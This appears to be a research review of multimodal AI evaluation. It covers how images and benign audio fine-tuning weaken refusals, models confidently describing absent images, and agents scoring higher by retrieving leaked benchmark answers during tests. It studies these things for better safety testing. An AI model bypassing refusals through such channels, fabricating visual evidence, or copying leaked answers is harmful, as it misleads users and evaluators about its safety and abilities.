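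The team also read 200 unsafe answers from Qwen3-VL-8B. In 37%, the model seemed to ignore the danger in the picture. In the other 63%, it responded to the dangerous element without treating it as a safety problem, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving tips on swapping its parts. *MMAligner* (2026) similarly attributes the fall in refusals in four open models to the safety mechanism, not to a failure to perceive the harmful intent.

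Xiao and colleagues' attention figures are less persuasive. In the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the model's attention to text, while image patches with a harmful meaning received 3.0% of its attention to the image. An image can take up hundreds of tokens (576 in LLaVA-1.5), so any one part tends to get a small share. They also compared text requests that the model refused with image requests that it didn't.

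One simple explanation for this dependence on words is that developers did most of the safety training in text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) credits Wei and colleagues with the general idea of mismatched generalisation, in which a model gains abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. If this is right, safety examples with images should help more than text examples. Pan and colleagues found that they did when they trained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on each.

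### Harmless recordings can weaken refusals

A company might fine-tune an audio model on customer calls that contain nothing harmful. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs*, Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2026) tested whether such training is safe. They fine-tuned three models on harmless spoken questions, then gave them harmful requests spoken by a synthetic voice.

Before it was trained on harmless recordings, Kimi-Audio gave harmful answers to 4.6% of the requests in one benchmark. Training it on the quarter of the recordings whose words were closest in meaning to harmful requests raised that rate to 87.1%. A random quarter raised it only to 5.4%, but a random three-quarters raised it to 32.7%. The 87.1% is a worst case, found by searching for the most damaging data, but a company could still raise the rate substantially without such a search.

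The audio encoder stayed fixed throughout, so recordings still reached the rest of the model in the same form. This points to a change in how the language model responds to them. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests reduced the rate to nearly zero on this benchmark. The models could apparently still recognise harmful requests, unless the instruction simply made them refuse more requests of all kinds.

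Measurements of the activations support the same interpretation. In the late layers, the activations moved away from refusal along a direction that separated refusals from harmful answers before training. But for Qwen2.5-Omni, the team had to calculate that direction from 519 refusals and one harmful answer, so it may reflect quirks of that one request.

Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the same recordings to check whether the audio itself was the cause. The table shows how often each model gave harmful answers to spoken requests after training on the closest quarter of the data.

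| Model | Before training | After training on audio | After training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7% | 20.2% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2% | 9.4% | 16.4% |

Training on audio did the damage in one model, while training on transcripts did more damage in the other. Roh and colleagues attribute this to the projector, which compresses recordings into a region far from text in Audio Flamingo 3 but passes them on nearly unchanged in Qwen2.5-Omni. Their explanation is plausible, but two models aren't enough to establish it. The results show that a developer can't assume text training is harmless for speech, or the reverse.

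### Some images make a model more cautious

Whether adding an image weakens a model's refusals seems to depend on the image. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same 313 harmful instructions and varied the images. GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 1.3% of the instructions without an image, to none with a harmless unrelated image, and to 28.4% with one type of published attack image. The other models followed the same pattern, with one exception.

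Attack images differ from ordinary photos in many ways at once, and the team could isolate the effect of only one property, whether the scene was related to the request. When they paired each request with a scene made for a different request, the attack success rate against Qwen3-VL-8B fell by 12 points. It fell by 9 points when the swapped scene came from the same category of harm. The other four models showed no significant effect.

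The shuffled scenes, which showed harmful subjects unrelated to the request, may even have lowered some models' ASR compared with neutral, unrelated photos. Qwen3-VL-8B's ASR was 17% with the scenes and 24% with the photos, and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking's was 81% and 86%. Gemma-3-4B's ASR was higher with the scenes, at 60% compared with 41%. The scenes were computer-generated and the photos were not, so the harmful subjects may not have caused the differences. Chen and colleagues also found that automatic judges disagreed by around 10 points, more than the differences for Qwen and GLM.

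Adding a blank image to a typed request tests whether the presence of an image alone changes the answer. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, sent ten models 472 typed harmful requests with and without a blank image. The refusal rate changed by less than 2 points in six of the models. With the image, it rose from 85.6% to 95.6% in Qwen3-VL-2B and by nearly 4 points in Gemma-4-31B, but fell by 5 to 8 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. These results don't support the idea that adding a blank image generally makes models more likely to comply. However, the researchers chose requests that models usually refuse as text, so the results might differ for borderline requests.

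Activations in newer models can lean towards refusal instead. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, asked models to caption safe and unsafe images. In Gemma 3, both kinds of image produced activations that pointed strongly towards refusal along a direction calculated from text. The problem was milder in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5, where the direction barely distinguished safe images from unsafe ones. Yet without intervention, Gemma 3 refused to caption only 18.2% of the unsafe images, so an activation's raw position along this direction is a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

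The team then subtracted the average activation for plain, randomly coloured images, which separated the safe images from the unsafe ones. Strengthening the refusal direction after this step raised Qwen3-VL's refusals of unsafe images from 14.2% to 78.5%, and its refusals of safe ones from 0.1% to 2.2%. Much of the problem in these models therefore does look like a uniform offset that obscures usable information about danger.

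This doesn't directly contradict the 2025 result, because D'Incà and colleagues used a captioning task and measured the activations, while Zou and colleagues measured the change from a matched text request. But other models may not shift in the same direction as LLaVA-1.5.

### Models trained on images from the start

Most of this evidence comes from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, built by adding an encoder to an existing language model. Little work from 2026 examines the internal causes in models trained jointly on several modalities. The most useful comparison is again by Li, Zhang and colleagues. It covers ten models, including four that their developers released as natively multimodal.

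The table gives refusal rates. In the last two columns, the typed question was neutral and asked for the steps of the activity shown, so the harmful content came only from the image.

| Model | Typed harmful request, no image | Neutral question, harmful scene | Neutral question, harmful text in image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 93.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 50.8% | 93.9% |
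| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% |
| Average of six models with an added encoder | 92.4% | 68.3% | 86.7% |

All four natively multimodal models refused requests more often when they appeared as printed words than as pictured scenes. Gemma-4-31B and the standard Qwen3.5-9B did well on both, but the other two did worse on scenes than the average for models with an added encoder. Models may refuse scenes less often partly because a scene conveys a harmful purpose less clearly than a sentence does.

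The team also looked for *neurons* (single numbers within an activation) that cause refusals. They found 48 to 130 per model using text requests and at most nine using images. Disabling the text neurons cut refusals of harmful scenes by 33 points in Qwen3.5-9B, 26 in Gemma-4-31B and 9 in the Thinking version of Qwen3.5. It made no difference in GLM, which rarely refused the scenes anyway. Disabling the image neurons had no consistent effect in any of the models that had them. Even in models trained jointly, refusals of pictures seem to depend largely on features that also handle text. However, the search could have missed a visual mechanism spread over many neurons, and further tests suggested the visual signal is spread out.

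The study doesn't isolate the effect of joint training, because the two groups of models also differ in their data and safety training. Outside researchers can't isolate that effect in closed commercial models either. They can only observe how the models behave, and the models sometimes do better with images. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) found that stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.5, showed more awareness of risk in conversations with images than in text-only versions.

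### What each cause means for testing

Forgetting is another reason to repeat the typed tests whenever training has changed the language model. Even if the developer trained only the projector, evaluators can learn little from the old typed results about requests with images, because the embedding gap that Yang and colleagues measured appears even when the language model is frozen.

Given the audio results, evaluators should also repeat safety tests after later fine-tuning, including customers' fine-tuning on harmless data, and should cover every type of input the product accepts. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) reports that after training on a narrow set of harmful examples, Gemma3-4B showed substantially more misaligned behaviour in tests with images than in text-only tests.

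Testers can easily check for the effects of an activation shift by running the same typed requests with no image, a blank image and an ordinary photo. If the refusal rate changes, the presence of an image matters for that model. If it doesn't, they still have to test images that carry part of the request. Probes of the model's activations can help explain a failure, but they can't replace these tests.

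If refusals depend on words, a test set made only of printed text will make a model look safer than it is, so testers should include pictured dangers. They should also record whether the model recognised the danger, as with the household chemicals in *CSR-Bench*. Each request should be rendered in more than one way, because Chen and colleagues found a 19-point difference in Gemma-3-4B's attack success rate between two versions of an attack image that differed mainly in padding and borders.

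Harmless requests belong in the test set too. The models in Li, Zhang and colleagues' study refused 0.9% to 6.1% of harmless typed questions without an image, and 3.5% to 41.6% when an unrelated harmful image was attached. A developer who tested only harmful requests could mistake this rise in refusals for better judgement.

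## Can a model score well on image questions without using the image?

A model can score well above chance on questions about images without seeing the images. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested GPT-5.1 without images on the 1,730 questions of MMMU-Pro, a university-level test with four answer options per question. The model got 48% right, compared with 76% with the images and 25% for random guessing. The 48% is a *blind baseline*, the score a model gets without the image, audio or video that the questions refer to.

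A high blind baseline means that the ordinary score mixes what the model gets from the images with what it can work out from the text, and nobody can separate the two from the 76% alone. A developer who has just added image input could think the model is good with images when it is really good with text. However, a high blind baseline doesn't prove that a model ignores images when it has them.

### Where the answers come from

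Some image questions contain their own answer. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024) quotes one from an existing benchmark: "What is the shape of the round dirt circle?" Others need only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. Larger models tend to know more, so this problem can grow as models improve. Brown, Yang and colleagues found in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) that GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the images.

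The answer options also contain hints. Exam writers often make the correct option longer and more specific than the others, or put words such as "always" and "never" into the wrong ones. In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models exploit these habits in medical questions. They edited the options to remove the cue, kept the image and the correct answer, and ran 17 model configurations on both versions. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points on 306 questions where the correct option had stood out for its length or detail, and by 3.5 points on 101 questions where absolute wording had made the wrong options implausible. After the length edits, models chose the rewritten wrong option 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. This suggests they had been following the cue, although the rewriting may also have made the wrong option more believable.

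Other cues appear only when a test's questions are compared. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench, which asks about spaces shown on video, have the answer "2". Some CV-Bench questions ask which of two objects is closer. According to Brown and colleagues, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is never closer in the 42 that mention one.

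Finally, the model may have met the test during training, since most benchmarks are public. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on two medical benchmarks rose when the prompt merely named the benchmark. The model had probably learned either the benchmark's habits or some of its questions. (A model with a search tool can also find published answers while taking the test.)

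Images can also leak answers, for example through a printed label that names the disease. Wang and colleagues found 65 high-risk cases of this kind in six medical datasets. A blind baseline can't detect them, because the model needs the image to read the label.

### Describing images that aren't there

Asadi and colleagues tested four leading models from 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini Pro, 2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks. Three covered radiology, microscopy and medical exams, and three were general, including two based on video. The team asked each question with and without the images, using the same wording, and then calculated a ratio:

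mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

The models' answers often didn't mention that an image was missing. In a separate test of 200 open-ended questions, sent without images or further instructions, leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a *mirage*. With no image, Gemini 3 Pro gave a number plate as "BYR 3342" and counted 98 people in a crowd. The team also asked it to diagnose five kinds of missing medical image, 200 times each, with a prompt that falsely listed one attachment. Diseases outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined, and heart attacks and melanomas were among the most frequent.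 If an upload failed in a hospital system, the model could therefore report a made-up emergency.

Prompts have a large effect on this behaviour. When the prompt included a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90–100% of the time. The six benchmark tests used similar prompts, and the multiple-choice ones required exactly one answer. The blind scores are therefore poor evidence of how often a model would produce a mirage if it were free to decline, though they are good evidence of how much the question text reveals about the answers.

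In another experiment, Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy was lower than when it was left to assume an image on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two. If the subjects were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

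The team suggests that a model acting as if it can see uses hidden patterns in the benchmark that it doesn't use when it knows it is guessing. That is plausible, but the guessing prompt also asked for a reason, which may have affected the answers, and the comparison covers only one model. Testers should still remove the image without telling the model, because asking it to guess can make a benchmark seem to have fewer of these patterns than it does.

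Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On test questions it had not seen, it beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the questions in its original training. The result is strong evidence that a top score on ReXVQA doesn't require the ability to read an X-ray. It is weak evidence about the radiologists' skill, since they presumably hadn't studied 100,000 questions in the same style.

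### Allowing for lucky guesses

The mirage score overstates how much a model gets from the text, because some of its correct answers without images are lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 60% with images and 45% without on a test with four options. Its mirage score is 45 ÷ 60 = 75%. Random guessing would earn 25%, and subtracting that from both scores lowers the ratio to (45 − 25) ÷ (60 − 25) = 57%.

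The subtraction follows from assuming that a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k) ÷ 4, so k = (accuracy − 25%) ÷ 75%. In the example, k is 46.7% with images and 26.7% without, and the second figure is 57% of the first.

The distortion is worst for models that use images poorly. A model that scores 30% with images and 25% without gets nothing from the text, yet its mirage score is 83%. Yes/no questions make the problem worse because guessing scores about 50%. VQA-RAD, the study's radiology benchmark, consists of such questions, which may partly explain why medical benchmarks looked so susceptible.

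The next table applies the correction to Asadi and colleagues' results on MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | After subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |

The corrected figures are still large, especially since MMMU-Pro was meant to exclude questions that text-only models could answer. But they are well below 70–80%, and they are lower for models that do better with images.

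Asadi and colleagues also state that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was higher than the accuracy that images added, which is equivalent to a mirage score above 50%. Their own counts include two exceptions, both for Gemini 3 Pro. On MicroVQA, the microscopy benchmark, it correctly answered 335 of the 1,042 questions (32.1%) without images and 68.8% with them, so the images added 36.7 points. On MedXpertQA-MM, the medical exam benchmark, it scored 37.9% without images, and the images added 39.9 points. The counts may come from a different run, but the claim is too strong either way.

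### Why training lets a model skip the image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. Training reduces a model's *loss*, a penalty that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Ahmed and colleagues compare the best possible model that ignores images with the best possible model that uses them, and show that their losses differ by

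I(A; V | Q)

The *conditional mutual information* is how much the image V reveals about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose 95% of the bananas in the training data are yellow, the rest are green, and every question asks for the colour. Without the image, the best a model can do is give "yellow" a probability of 95%, for an average loss of 0.29 bits. Using the image can reduce that loss to zero. If half the bananas were green, the difference would be one bit. A model therefore gains less from the image when the answer is easier to predict from the question.

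Training data also rarely include a missing or mismatched image, so the model never learns how to handle one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that it answers as if given the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Medical images often enter datasets because they show something noteworthy, which would explain the excess of alarming diagnoses. This account of what the model does with a missing image is an assumption that fits the observations, unlike the result about losses, which is proved.

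### Subtracting instead of dividing

*Mirage* was not the first study to separate the two sources of a score. In 2024, *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* introduced MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 questions that people had checked for dependence on the image, together with two measures:

multimodal gain = score with images − score without images

multimodal leakage = max(0, score without images − score of the original language model)

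The second measure, leakage, compares a multimodal model run without images with the language model its developers started from. If the multimodal model scores higher, its multimodal training data may have contained the test questions. Sphinx-X-MoE, for example, scored 44.8% on MMMU with images and 43.6% without, while its original language model, Mixtral-8x7B, scored 25.7%. Its multimodal gain was 1.2 points and its leakage was 17.9 points.

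The leakage figure depends heavily on how testers prompt the original model. Text-only models sometimes refuse a question about an image or answer in the wrong format, and both count as errors. When testers gave Mixtral two worked examples to reduce these errors, it scored 35.1%, which would cut the leakage to 8.5 points. On another benchmark, SEED, the same change would cut GPT-4V's leakage from 18.3 points to 1.6. The multimodal models got no examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but it shows that much of the apparent leakage could come from multimodal models complying better with the test format.

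The multimodal leakage metric can also miss real leaks. If the original language model had already memorised the questions, both scores are high, so the difference is near zero. A model trained on text and images from the start has no original language model to compare with.

Multimodal gain needs no such comparison, but it measures whether images help, not whether the model uses them. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento et al., 2026) calls the same difference *visual gain* and pairs it with a *blind gap*, the blind score minus the score for random guessing. The paper audits four video benchmarks about traffic accidents. One of them, MM-AU, always asks what caused the accident and offers five possible causes. The same answer, word for word, is correct 234 times.

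InternVL3.5-8B scored 60.3% on MM-AU without the video and 50.9% with it, giving it a blind gap of 40.3 points and a visual gain of −9.5. The video changed the model's answers, mostly for the worse, so the model can't have ignored it. A gain near zero could mean either that a model ignores the images or that the images correct as many answers as they make wrong.

### Deleting the compromised questions

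*Mirage* proposes a remedy called *B-Clean*, which filters the benchmark's questions. Testers first run the benchmark without the images on every model they want to compare, and delete each question that at least one model answers correctly. They then compare the models on the remaining questions, with images. Testers can also train a text-only model on the deleted questions and the benchmark's training set, and delete any questions that model can answer.

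Asadi and colleagues applied B-Clean, without the optional step, to three benchmarks and three models. It removed between 74% and 77% of the questions. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 fell from 76.0% to 67.1% and Gemini 3 Pro from 81.0% to 72.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at about 68%. This put Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of GPT-5.1, and the reverse happened on MedXpertQA-MM. The team thinks these ranking changes indicate that shortcuts had inflated the original results. However, the new leads were only 1.1 points on 428 questions and 2.0 points on 514, which could easily be due to chance.

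B-Clean also deletes many questions that do require the image. Even if the text contained no clues, at least one of three models guessing independently among four options would be correct on 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58% of the questions. Real models share some of their guesses, so fewer questions would be removed by chance, but chance probably accounts for a sizeable part of the 75% removed from MMMU-Pro.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample. The cleaning keeps only questions that every model answered incorrectly without the image, so many of them have text that suggests a wrong answer. On the cleaned version of MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

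The same effect appears in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, MedQA-MM, which contains 1,000 medical questions that they filtered and repaired to weaken shortcuts. Text-only accuracy is 5.2%, far below chance. Filtering can also concentrate badly made questions. Of 70 sampled errors on MedQA-MM, 29 came from problems with the question or the data, the largest group, and only 15 were failures to understand the image. A low score on a cleaned test therefore doesn't directly measure how poorly a model understands images. Asadi and colleagues themselves recommend B-Clean only for comparing the models used in the cleaning.

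Korkut and colleagues criticize B-Clean more harshly, but their numbers don't support the criticism. They report that it left a visual gain of −19.9 points on MM-AU and −10.7 on a second traffic benchmark, and conclude that it removes the visually useful questions. By their own definition of visual gain, the accuracies in the same table give +8.6 and +30.6, both higher than for the filter they propose instead. The −10.7 matches the drop in accuracy with video after filtering, which is a different quantity. However, the positive gains overstate how much the video helps, because the cleaning pushed the blind scores below chance.

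In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) use a rule that is less sensitive to luck. They gave five models the text of 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks and collected eight answers per model to each question. They removed a question only if average accuracy exceeded 50%, or 80% for yes/no questions. Random guesses among four options average about 25%, so luck alone would rarely remove a question. The filter removed 40.7% of the questions. Average text-only accuracy was 66.7% on AI2D, a benchmark about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. The five models were mostly small and inexpensive, and stronger ones could probably answer more questions correctly from the text alone.

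### What a chance-level blind score leaves open

*SuperMemory-VQA* (Alam, Siam et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark for assistants in smart glasses, with questions about what the wearer did, saw or heard over hours or days. Alam and colleagues gave the text of 1,017 questions to Qwen3-8B, a text-only model. It answered 242 correctly, or 23.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They conclude that the text leaks minimal information about the answers.

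That conclusion holds for this model and these questions. The 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 26%, so Qwen3-8B had at most a slight advantage over guessing. But all the questions came from one of the ten participants, and a larger model might know more about how people cook or tidy up. The test also removed video and speech together, so we can't tell from it whether a system needs both.

The biggest gap is that Qwen3-8B had no chance to learn the benchmark's habits. Brown and colleagues measure this with a method they call a test-set stress-test:

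1. Divide the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a text-only model on the questions and correct answers in four of the parts.
3. Score it on the fifth part, which it has not seen.
4. Repeat until each part has served once as the fifth.

The table shows the results for Qwen2-7B, which was never given an image or video. Each score is the average probability the model gave to the correct option.

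| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, multiple choice | 25.5% | 39.1% | 13.6 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3% | 60.3% | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2% | 29.5% | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2% | 33.4% | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2% | 33.6% | −0.7 |

Before training, scores on VSI-Bench and MMStar were both close to 25%, so the two benchmarks seemed equally free of patterns a model could exploit. After training, it was clear that VSI-Bench had far more of them. SuperMemory-VQA could resemble either benchmark. AI models drafted its questions and people then reviewed them. Each question has four options: a correct answer, a vague one, a wrong one and "unanswerable". If a trained model learned to recognise the vague option by its wording and to rule out "unanswerable", it could get half of the answerable questions right by guessing between the remaining two.

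Developers can mistake gains from patterns like these for progress, even if nobody trains on the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with video and by 18.8 without it. A developer who looked only at the first number would report a large improvement in spatial understanding, even though a model could achieve most of that gain without the video.

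The stress-test can miss questions that a model answers from general knowledge. It found almost no patterns to learn in MMMU, although GPT-4o answers more than half of the multiple-choice questions without the images, mainly from general knowledge. Evaluators therefore need to test both a strong model without extra training, to detect answers it already knows, and a trained model, to detect patterns it could learn. The second check took only about 36 minutes on one chip for the 5,130 questions in VSI-Bench.

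### Which part of the question supplied the answer?

A blind baseline removes the image but keeps both the question and the answer options. Wang and colleagues separated the effects of these two inputs by removing inputs in turn, and averaged the results over 13 configurations of open models.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer options only | 29.7% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
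| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image, question and options | 62.6% |

Adding the image raises the model's score by 14.1 points when the model otherwise has only the answer options, but by only 8.7 points when it also has the question. Neither number is the image's true contribution, because the question and the image partly contain the same information. If the question describes a patient's symptoms and the scan shows their cause, either may be enough to answer correctly.

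Removing inputs shows which ones a model can answer without, but not which ones it relies on when all of them are available. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this reliance inside two open models. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words with and without the image, and "not mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was removed. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the model's activations when the image was present.

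On VQA-RAD, the probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple classifier that used only the words of the answers reached 62% and 59%. On MMMU-Pro, the probes reached 65% and 58%, and the word classifier reached 58% and 55%. The activations seem to contain some information about mirages beyond the wording, but not enough for a reliable detector.

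A second kind of probe, which used the difference between the activations with and without the image, did much better, reaching 96–97% on VQA-RAD. But the labels came from comparing the model's answers with and without the image, so the probe may mostly have detected that the answer had changed.

The labels are also uncertain, because a model that answers "yellow" with and without a photo of a banana may have checked the photo and found that it matched the expected color. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe such mirages directly and that their evidence is correlational. They propose that models sometimes answer from textual patterns alone and sometimes build a false internal picture. If so, removing cues from the text would fix only the first problem. This is still a hypothesis based on two models. Probes also can't replace tests that change the image.

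### When the picture answers a question about sound

The same problem appears when a developer adds sound to a model that already accepts video. A question may be meant to require both, but if the video shows a dog with its mouth open, a model can guess that the dog is barking without hearing it. *Boosting Omni-Modal Language Models* (StepFun-Audio Team, 2026) checked nine audio-visual benchmarks for questions that a model could answer from the picture and text alone.

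Models can answer many of the questions in Daily-Omni, a set of 1,197 questions about everyday videos, without the sound. Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Thinking, which can't accept sound, scored 54.6%, while Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a smaller model that received both picture and sound, scored 51.5%. A developer could therefore report a respectable audio-visual score for a model that can't process sound.

To build a cleaner test, the team had Qwen3-VL try each question 16 times without sound and removed any question it answered correctly at least once. This left 237 questions in Daily-Omni. Across all nine benchmarks, the total fell from 16,968 to 8,551, but that drop understates how many questions the model could answer without sound, because the team left two benchmarks unfiltered. In the seven it filtered, only 3,620 of 12,037 questions (30%) remained.

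The rule exaggerates in the other direction because it treats one lucky guess the same as 16 correct answers. With four options, 16 independent random guesses would include a correct one 99% of the time. Qwen3-VL's answers were clearly not that random, since a fifth of Daily-Omni remained after filtering. The filter also doesn't check whether sound alone would be enough to answer a question.

Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the differences between the benchmarks. Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B-Thinking, which accepts audio, dropped from 70.7% to 42.6% on Daily-Omni after the filtering. On Video-Holmes, which uses short suspense films, nearly half of the questions remained and the same model dropped only from 53.6% to 46.3%. Developers who want to show that their model can use audio should at least report its score without it.

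### When is it legitimate to answer from the text?

Using the text is often part of the task, since doctors also read a patient's history as well as the scan, and the history may narrow down the diagnosis. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should judge cues question by question. An arrow on an image may define the task in one question and give away the answer in another. A chest tube may be the finding the question asks about, or an accidental clue that someone has already treated the patient. If a hospital wants to know how often a model is right given the same information as a doctor, the score with all inputs is the relevant one, but it is poor evidence that the model can read scans.

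Shortcuts also matter less for ranking models than for judging what they can do. Yuan and colleagues removed 69% of their 23,250 questions, discarding those that models could answer from text, that nearly all models got right, or that were faulty. The ranking of 27 models hardly changed (the old and new orders had a correlation of 0.98), but average scores fell by about 20%. A buyer could therefore have used the original benchmarks to choose between models, but not to judge whether any of them was good enough at interpreting images.

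A model that answers image questions correctly from the text alone will fail when the image contradicts what the text suggests, and its score can hide this. A model that always gives the usual height of a refrigerator, for example, will be right in most kitchens but wrong in one with an unusually small refrigerator. Testers can check for this by keeping the question and changing the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested each question with the correct image, a black image, a wrong image of the same kind, and an unrelated image. A model that answers as if nothing had changed has failed, even if its answer happens to match the key, because it presents the answer as based on evidence it doesn't have.

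They also showed that training can reduce the problem. They trained ten open models on all four versions, with the instruction to answer only when the image was correct and to decline otherwise. On new questions with an invalid image, the share of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages on black images disappeared, and most of the rest involved wrong images of the same kind, such as another patient's X-ray. General refusal training did not have this effect, and neither did an objective derived directly from the theory, which only rewarded models for distinguishing correct images from incorrect ones.

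Across four training runs of the same model, the trained models also declined between 3.5% and 25% of questions whose image was correct. A developer using this method needs to measure both errors, because a model that refuses a quarter of valid X-rays can have a good mirage rate but be of little use to a radiologist.

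## What do web search, documents and screen control hide or expose?

A search tool can hide weak reasoning, because the model may find the answers to its test online. It also exposes the model to text written by strangers, some of whom may want to change what it does. Testing the model without its tools reveals neither problem. In the published measurements, leaked answers seem to have raised scores by no more than a few points in most cases. Planted instructions have worked in between none and about half of attempts, depending on the model, the tool and the safeguards.

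### Looking up the answers

Developers publish most benchmarks so that other people can repeat the results. The questions are available on dataset sites such as Hugging Face, and exam questions also circulate on revision sites and forums. During a test, a model with a search tool can search for part of a question and find the same question with its answer. If the model gives that answer, the scorer marks it correct. Researchers call this *search-time contamination*.

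A check of the training data can't detect answers leaked through web search, because they don't have to be in that data. A model that finished training before a benchmark existed can still find the benchmark online, and it could score higher a month later because somebody has posted the answers.

The log of what a model searched for and opened can show whether it found a benchmark's questions or answers online during a test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, credit Han and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data and evaluations, with the first formal account of this problem in 2025. Han's team looked for Hugging Face addresses among the pages that agents retrieved. That method misses forums and revision sites, and an address alone doesn't show that the agent saw an answer. Wang and colleagues therefore recorded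 separately whether a search returned a benchmark-related address, whether a page contained the question, and whether it also contained the answer.

Researchers tested Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent that searches the web over many steps, on six sets of medical questions. A second model judged whether the retrieved pages contained the answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
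|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

When the agent found an answer, it usually used it. On MedQA, its current answer was right in 3 of 39 cases when the leak appeared and in 35 of 39 one step later. (The first number is low partly because the team counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet proposed an answer.)

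But leaks explain only part of what search added. On MedXpertQA, search raised accuracy by 12 points, and the 23 questions with retrieved answers can account for at most 0.9 points of that gain. On MedMCQA, where leaks were far more common, accuracy on the questions without a retrieved answer was about 85%, roughly 2 points below the overall score. That 2-point estimate assumes the leaked questions were no harder than the rest. They may well have been harder, because an agent that struggles with a question searches longer and has more chances to find a leak.

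Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. That figure seems to be the difference between the score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and the score on the 77 with no sign of contamination (20.8%). For 66 of the other 72 questions, the only sign was a suspicious address in the search results. The agent retrieved the answers to three of the 72, which can't have added more than 2 points to the overall score. The true effect could be larger if the detector missed some leaks. It found 83% of the answer leaks that people had identified in Medbullets.

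A system can also find many leaked answers without its score rising much. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added at most three points. The same exposure could make the score meaningless on a test that the model mostly fails without search.

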